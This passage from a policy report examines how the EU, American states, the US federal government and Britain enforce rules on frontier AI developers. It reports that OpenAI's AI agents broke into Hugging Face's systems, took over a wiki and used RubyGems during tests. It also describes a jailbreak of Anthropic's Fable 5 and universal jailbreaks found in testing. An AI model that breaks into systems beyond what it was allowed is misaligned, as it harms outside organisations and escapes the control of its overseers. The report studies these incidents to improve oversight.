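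Someone other than the official who deals with the firm every day should check that it has fixed the problem it reported. In the Southwest case, one of the regulator's supervisors could accept the airline's report and close the case alone. A second signature helped less than it should have, because managers often signed without evidence that the airline had fixed anything. If an AI developer reports a faulty safety test, a second team could repeat the corrected test before the agency closes the case.

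Close relationships did not always produce collusion. Stimpson and his colleagues visited many FAA offices that dealt with a single airline and found most of them professional and harmonious. They also pointed out that a crash is a catastrophe for both the airline and its passengers, so an airline's interests are closer to the public's than those of many regulated firms. An AI developer would also suffer from a disaster that people could trace to its model, but much of the harm might fall on others, and the developer might expect that if it held back, a rival would cause the same disaster.

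These histories almost certainly make close supervision look worse than it is, because Congress holds hearings when an agency fails, but nobody investigates when a phone call persuades an airline to replace a part. The FAA's programme handled more than 100 disclosures a month, and few of them attracted any attention. Some of those quiet cases were probably successes, and others may have involved collusion that no one exposed. An AI agency could make its record easier to judge by having outsiders review a random sample of closed cases every year.

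## The European Union's first enforcement against AI model providers

The American agencies in these case histories had known their firms for years, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for AI developers only on August 2, 2026. The Act sets up the fullest enforcement pyramid that any government has yet applied to frontier developers.

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists extra duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.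 The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules.

### The steps in the AI Act

Officials can talk to a company informally before using any formal powers. The table draws on 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, and a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| Step | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Meet the company and ask it questions |
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information |
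| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it |
| Article 93 | Require the company to obey the rules or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Article 101 | Fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

A recall can be harsher than a fine, although the fine comes last in the Act. A company with a turnover of €20bn would risk a fine of up to €600m. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a year-long ban there would cost it about €4bn in revenue. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) calls a recall the Act's sharpest weapon. It would also be hard to use, because European businesses would lose the model. The company could still sell it elsewhere.

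The Commission can also fine a company up to the same 3 percent for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request under Article 91, even if the company's models are safe. Misleading statements in an informal meeting don't carry this fine. The Commission can therefore raise the financial risk of dishonesty by putting its questions in a formal request, without accusing the company of anything. Someone still has to notice that an answer is false, and the Commission's power to test the model itself should help.

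According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Companies also have a right to be heard. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, covers how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission picks independent experts to help evaluate it. In proceedings that could end in a fine, it also lets companies see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. The nursing home research suggests that such rights may improve compliance as well as protecting companies in court.

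### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states its duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance in other ways. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories write their own safety frameworks, which makes the arrangement close to enforced self-regulation.

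The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that the Commission has promised signatories of the Code "increased trust" and plans to concentrate on whether they follow it. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Trusting signatories from the start resembles the opening move of tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate. But signing the Code doesn't prove that a company will follow it, and the Davis-Besse case showed the risk of trusting a company before checking its claims.

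When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had publicly refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

There is little sign so far that the Commission has treated signatories more leniently. The toughest reported steps concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed in full. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but reports of planned investigations name only the two signatories. This isn't good evidence that signing makes no difference, because the incidents may have differed in seriousness and the Commission may have taken steps against Meta in private.

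### From informal talks to formal requests

Before August 2026, Commission officials had to rely on persuasion. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, and that officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. Around the same time, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

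Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that by June Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a company to cooperate more when an agency is about to gain strong powers. But Anthropic may simply have wanted to help defend European networks, and ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on models.

Reports disagree about when the first formal requests went out and how many companies received them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as August 24. This is consistent with what Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv on August 26, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives September 1, which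 is when the Commission announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

That total mostly reflects questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The Commission asked informally first and became more formal with the companies that did not respond, which is very close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

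A smaller number of companies, which Virkkunen did not give, received questions about safety. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they stop people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that not every provider got these questions, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Leaving out companies that had already given good answers would be a sensible reward for cooperation, but officials could also use this to favour companies they like. Without the names or the answers, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

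In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

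Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October. But Virkkunen's description closely matches the August questions, so October may only be when the public learned that the two companies had received them. The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to both companies but has not publicly said when.

The Commission's public warnings had meanwhile grown sharper. On September 11 Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.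 On the reported timetable, formal proceedings would begin about five months after the July incidents.

### How the Commission learned of OpenAI's incidents

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced its role five days later. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post.

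Senior Commission officials gave a different account on July 31, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents privately "before they become public" (Foo, 2026). Benifei sits in the Parliament and may not have known about those conversations. The officials were better placed to know, but they had a reason to sound well informed, and they did not say how much notice they got. In OpenAI's case, they probably meant before the company's own announcement, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

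The complaint looks stronger when applied to some of OpenAI's other incidents.

| Incident in 2026 | Did OpenAI file a report with the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes |
| A disused German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, spring | Yes, according to the Commission, which would not say when |
| RubyGems, an online software registry, May | No |
| An Australian government health portal, June | OpenAI has not said |

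Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that it did not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Regnier's confirmation that a report had arrived. The Next Web's account seems more reliable. Outside researchers revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. The wiki incident had gone on for two months, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company commented publicly.

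OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about RubyGems. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, which it defines as deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that damages nothing physical may not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code, neither of which binds a court, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. According to The Next Web, the Code gives companies five days to report one. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

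Companies have a second possible defence, because the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A released model also took part, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that this was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act. That argument would not apply if a future incident involved only unreleased models.

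This uncertainty weakens the incentive to report. Suppose a developer expects a €60m fine if the Commission proves that it hid a reportable incident. It sees a 20 percent chance that the Commission will find out and a 50 percent chance that a court would then agree the incident was reportable. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × €60m, or €6m. If reporting would cost €10m in legal work and delays, the developer will keep quiet unless it values the Commission's trust highly enough. If the law clearly covered the incident, the expected fine would be €12m and reporting would be cheaper.

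The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the Commission clarify the definition and say whether it covers near misses. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Southwest case is a reason to make any further protection conditional on the company fixing the problem.

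### Staff, tip-offs and teams inside developers

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Federal Reserve's smallest team at the largest banks had 15 people, and a team of that size for each of nine AI developers would take 135. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

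The AI Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has a scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. They can help staff decide what to test and how to interpret the results, but someone still has to read the companies' answers and follow up on the weak ones.

Outsiders can help the AI Office find problems. It has opened three confidential channels:

- Anyone can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises.
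- People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the provider of that model.

Business customers may be the most useful of these sources. They use the models every day, so they may notice when a model behaves differently from its documentation. They also depend on the provider, which is a good reason to keep their reports confidential.

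These channels fall well short of tripartism because public-interest groups can use them to complain but have no part in the AI Office's decisions. Confidentiality also makes it hard for the public to learn whether the Office followed up on a tip.

Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). A resident team might have heard about the wiki in the weeks when OpenAI's leaders knew about it and the public did not. But the Federal Reserve's teams show how easily people who work closely with a company can start to defer to it. A team would also take a large part of a 36-person unit. Because several of the developers are American, the EU would probably need their cooperation and perhaps the US government's.

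Martino Lena argues that access is not enough, because the Code leaves developers to decide which of their judgements are worth disclosing. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look less dangerous, and it would be hard to call that score false.

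Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Each developer would record what it decided and why. The AI Office could then compare developers and question those whose choices stood out. This would probably cost much less than resident teams, although it would still rely on developers to describe their choices accurately.

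### Early signs of honesty and capture

The Commission does not look captured so far. Within six weeks of gaining its powers, it had sent formal requests and publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. It now seems close to opening cases against two of the best-known developers. But the incidents behind those cases were already in the news, and even a captured agency would have struggled to ignore them. Knowing which companies the Commission excused from its safety questions would be better evidence, but it has not named them. Capture through favours or a shared outlook also tends to develop over years, and these officials have held their powers for only four months.

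The evidence on honesty is mixed. In May OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer access to a model, but it later failed to report the RubyGems incident. This suggests that officials should be careful about treating a company's cooperation in one area as a sign of openness in another.

All four of OpenAI's incidents also took place before August 2, 2026. Companies had been required to report incidents to the EU since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine them, so these cases cannot show whether the threat of fines makes reporting more honest.

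Incidents after that date will be a better test. Each time an outsider reveals one, the Commission can check whether the developer had already reported it. The share already reported would suggest how many of its other incidents the developer reports. If it had reported only two out of ten, there would probably be many more that the Commission had never heard about. The method would work best for break-ins and other incidents that affect someone else's systems, because outsiders are much less likely to discover a dangerous ability that a developer found in an unreleased model and kept to itself.

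## How American and British authorities have dealt with AI developers

Neither the United States nor Britain has a ladder of sanctions like the EU's. Three American states have passed AI safety laws that let them fine developers but not stop a release. The federal government has used export controls, which were not designed for AI, to force models off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent and can't punish anyone.

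| Response | American states | US federal government | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Letters from attorneys general | Voluntary testing before release | Voluntary testing before release |
| Formal demand for information | Subpoenas | No published procedure for AI | None |
| Fine | Up to $1m or $3m per violation | Only for breaking export controls | None |
| Withdrawal of a model | None under the AI safety laws | Export controls | None |

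### Three state laws

California's SB 53 came first, requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, but they differ in some details.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
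|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

The higher penalty for later violations is a small step towards escalation. These laws only triple the maximum, whereas high priority violators under the Clean Air Act paid about 13 times as much as regular ones. The sums are also small. A $3m penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer making $500m a year, the threshold for California's main duties. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers, so it should have staff who deal with the companies regularly.

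Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days and give state officials the full report if they ask (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The ban on financial interests presumably still allows an ordinary fee, so Illinois could repeat the problem in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself.

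### How the states have enforced the law

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

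The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder called the allegation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The California attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not say whether it was investigating.

California has no agency that must approve the framework and could have sent the unclear passage back, so a developer can benefit from its own vague drafting. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public since. The attorney general may have decided that OpenAI was right, settled the matter quietly or lacked the staff to judge it.

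States have acted more forcefully under older laws. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI for deceptive practices, accusing it of concealing serious risks posed by ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to the company on August 4. They argued that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records (state attorneys general, 2026). Iowa's attorney general also complained in a press release that OpenAI had played down the breach.

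Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A letter followed by a legal demand looks like the lower part of an enforcement pyramid, although it isn't clear whether Alabama acted because OpenAI responded poorly to the letter.

A developer would find it hard to capture 15 attorneys general. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several outside groups to be able to enforce the law because several enforcers are harder to capture than one. But no single state can offer a developer much in return for honesty. If a company reports a fault to California and California waives the fine, Alabama can still demand its records and Florida can still sue, so a developer deciding whether to report has to consider how every state is likely to respond.

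### The June 2026 export controls

U.S. federal officials began with persuasion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if their developers agree. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was very good at hacking, and withheld it from general release.

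On June 2 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for such models. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
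3. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

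At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The department cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

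The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, previously known, and could be found by other public models too. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

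Company staff and officials then met almost every day. On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

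### Whether this was escalation

The June order was probably not escalation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, because there is no public sign that Anthropic had refused a milder request. Scott's "broken pyramid" describes it better. The company had tested Fable 5 with the government, yet three days after the release it faced an order close to suspending a licence. Officials could instead have asked the company to block the technique, then set a deadline, and then restricted only the risky uses.

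The government was more responsive in easing the controls than in imposing them. It restored access in two stages as Anthropic fixed the problem and made commitments, and it kept the threat of reimposing the controls. However, the law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter does not define what would bring them back and sets no standard for other developers.

An emergency can justify skipping levels of the enforcement pyramid. The FAA grounded aircraft the day after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX, when a warning letter would have been too weak a response. If officials believed that foreign intelligence services could get a powerful hacking tool that weekend, a fast order made sense. But while passengers could see the hole in the aircraft, outsiders still can't judge how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was, because the government has not published its assessment.

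The episode may also discourage developers from reporting jailbreaks they find in their own models. Suppose a developer finds one and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials will hear about it from someone else. If they do, they will certainly withdraw the model. Reporting the jailbreak then lowers the risk of withdrawal only if the developer thinks officials are less than 20 percent likely to withdraw the model after an honest report. A developer that saw Fable 5 withdrawn could easily think the chance is higher, and might fix the fault without telling anyone.

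OpenAI seems to have taken the threat seriously. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Officials approved a broad launch in July. This is roughly how a benign big gun should work: one severe sanction makes developers more willing to grant later requests. But OpenAI was already working with the government before June 12 and might have agreed anyway.

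### The argument over federal licensing

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the risk itself and had not simply acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said the law did not require this for such a letter. He also warned that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

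Critics argue that a voluntary path backed by such a threat is a licensing system. Adam Conner makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but he objects that officials now decide in secret, without rules from Congress or a clear route to court. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise calls the arrangement involuntary preapproval.

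The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies can read it, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the public still does not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

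There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could publish a rough threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers would know when to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists worries that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

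The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If the government loses such a case, developers will learn that it cannot always carry out its strongest threat.

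Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this dispute makes it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt the company. No similar order against OpenAI became public after its models broke into Hugging Face, although that incident affected a real company's systems. The two cases differ in many ways, and officials may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria.

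An agency that punishes a firm for its politics damages cooperation in the same way as a captured agency, because the firm's treatment no longer depends on how well it complies. Tripartism could help with both problems, since an outside group with access to the evidence could object if the government treated a company too gently or too harshly.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 without enforcement powers. Developers give it access voluntarily, and that access is sometimes extensive. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI used many of them to make improvements. Anthropic also worked with the institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release.

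This kind of work gives the developer expert testers and lets the British institute learn about models before the public can use them. A developer also has less to fear from the institute than from CAISI. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's risk assessments come from CAISI, so a company that shows CAISI a weakness also reveals it to the department that can take its model off the market. Braithwaite's mine inspectors were told more when they came as friendly persuaders, and the British testers are in a similar position.

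The institute has published results that developers might not welcome. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But the 2024 report did not name the models. This probably helps the institute keep its access, but it also means that customers can't avoid the weakest model.

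A developer can also use the institute's name to its advantage. When Anthropic protested the June order, it listed the institute among those who had tested Fable 5 and said the tests showed that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Readers could not tell from that statement which results were the institute's.

The institute can't make a developer hand over a model, allow enough time for testing, fix a fault or delay a release. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing. The following April, Politico reported that most of the main developers had not yet given the institute access to their newest models before release. Access has improved since then, but a developer can still withdraw it, so each time the institute publishes, it has to consider whether the company will give it access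 again.

### METR's check on Anthropic

METR has no legal powers either, but its reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of whether a developer's safety report matches what the company believes. In spring 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey and argued that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and reviewed both the original and the expected changes.

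In its next report, in August, Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On the pace of research, it disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its main systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

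The company was less frank about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public report it ruled out a doubling so far, but in the private version it put the figure just below two and allowed that it might be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the company's own numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

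The public sentence was accurate about Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than two, and in the private version the company also called its central estimate more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was, so a reader would probably have concluded, wrongly, that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling.

A regulator would find it hard to punish this, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's lawyers could point to the 1.97. A request to correct the wording, which is at the base of the pyramid, would suit the case much better than a fine.

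METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
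- Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- AI was perhaps responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

These figures describe October, but the August report covered the period up to July, so the figures alone can't show that the report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it. Comparing the report's public and private versions gives better evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

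Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence because the evidence could help other developers. That reason is believable, and a good one for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

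These terms gave reviewers more freedom than earlier ones. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text. Another agreement let Anthropic veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the company removed nothing. By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so. METR had criticised the company in the spring and still got more access in the autumn, which is some evidence that repeated dealings can support honesty.

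On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic's public position had changed considerably since August, though the filing does not show that METR prompted the change.

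An agency with the power to demand documents, as the European Commission has, could have read the private report without an invitation. METR could read it only because Anthropic let it, and its findings are not evidence about developers that keep evaluators out. Anthropic drew criticism after opening its records. If a regulator had also fined Anthropic for what METR found, other developers would have had a good reason to refuse the next evaluator.

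## Proposals for an enforcement pyramid for frontier AI developers

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a law that would bar companies from training models with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff at every level and sit in on meetings. They would not need to open an investigation first, or to be invited, as METR had to be. They would also have wide discretion over what to do next. Wills expects them to begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

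This is close to responsive regulation, because supervisors would start with informal guidance and go easier on companies that were forthcoming. Like Schuett and colleagues, Wills thinks officials need to learn about AI before they write detailed rules. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), says governments should use supervision only if it could work, if no other kind of regulation would, and if the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is hard to be sure that nothing else would work, though, because governments have only just begun to try the alternatives.

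Some advocates of supervision have since proposed assigning a permanent team to each developer. Developers do most of their safety testing around the release of a new model, but some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, for example to help build the next one. A permanent team could monitor this internal use all year. It would mostly check how well the company managed its own risks, and would repeat a test if the result looked surprising. It could do most of this remotely, and the government could charge the developers for the cost.

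Even a large team would have to rely on the company to sort and summarise its records. Financial regulators partly address this problem by requiring firms' staff to use company email and messaging for work, so that supervisors can read what they wrote. An AI agency could do the same, although staff could still talk privately in person.

### Rival proposals

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to using the computing power spent on training a model to decide which developers to regulate. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator could then ask about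 everything the company does, including its security and the models it never releases. They also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous abilities, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Wills's supervisors could easily use this spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies should have to do. The options they mention range from publishing information to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's.

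Dean Ball has also proposed a scheme that relies much less on officials. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a government commission licenses private bodies to certify developers that choose to apply. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The certifier audits the developer every year and can withdraw the protection. If the certifier ignores breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

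Ball accepts that this is a blunt instrument. With nine developers, one certifier might cover four or five of them, and a government would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits over one company's misconduct. The scheme also offers little reward for reporting an accident inside the company, since the protection covers only misuse by others. A developer that behaves deceitfully loses its protection only if someone finds out.

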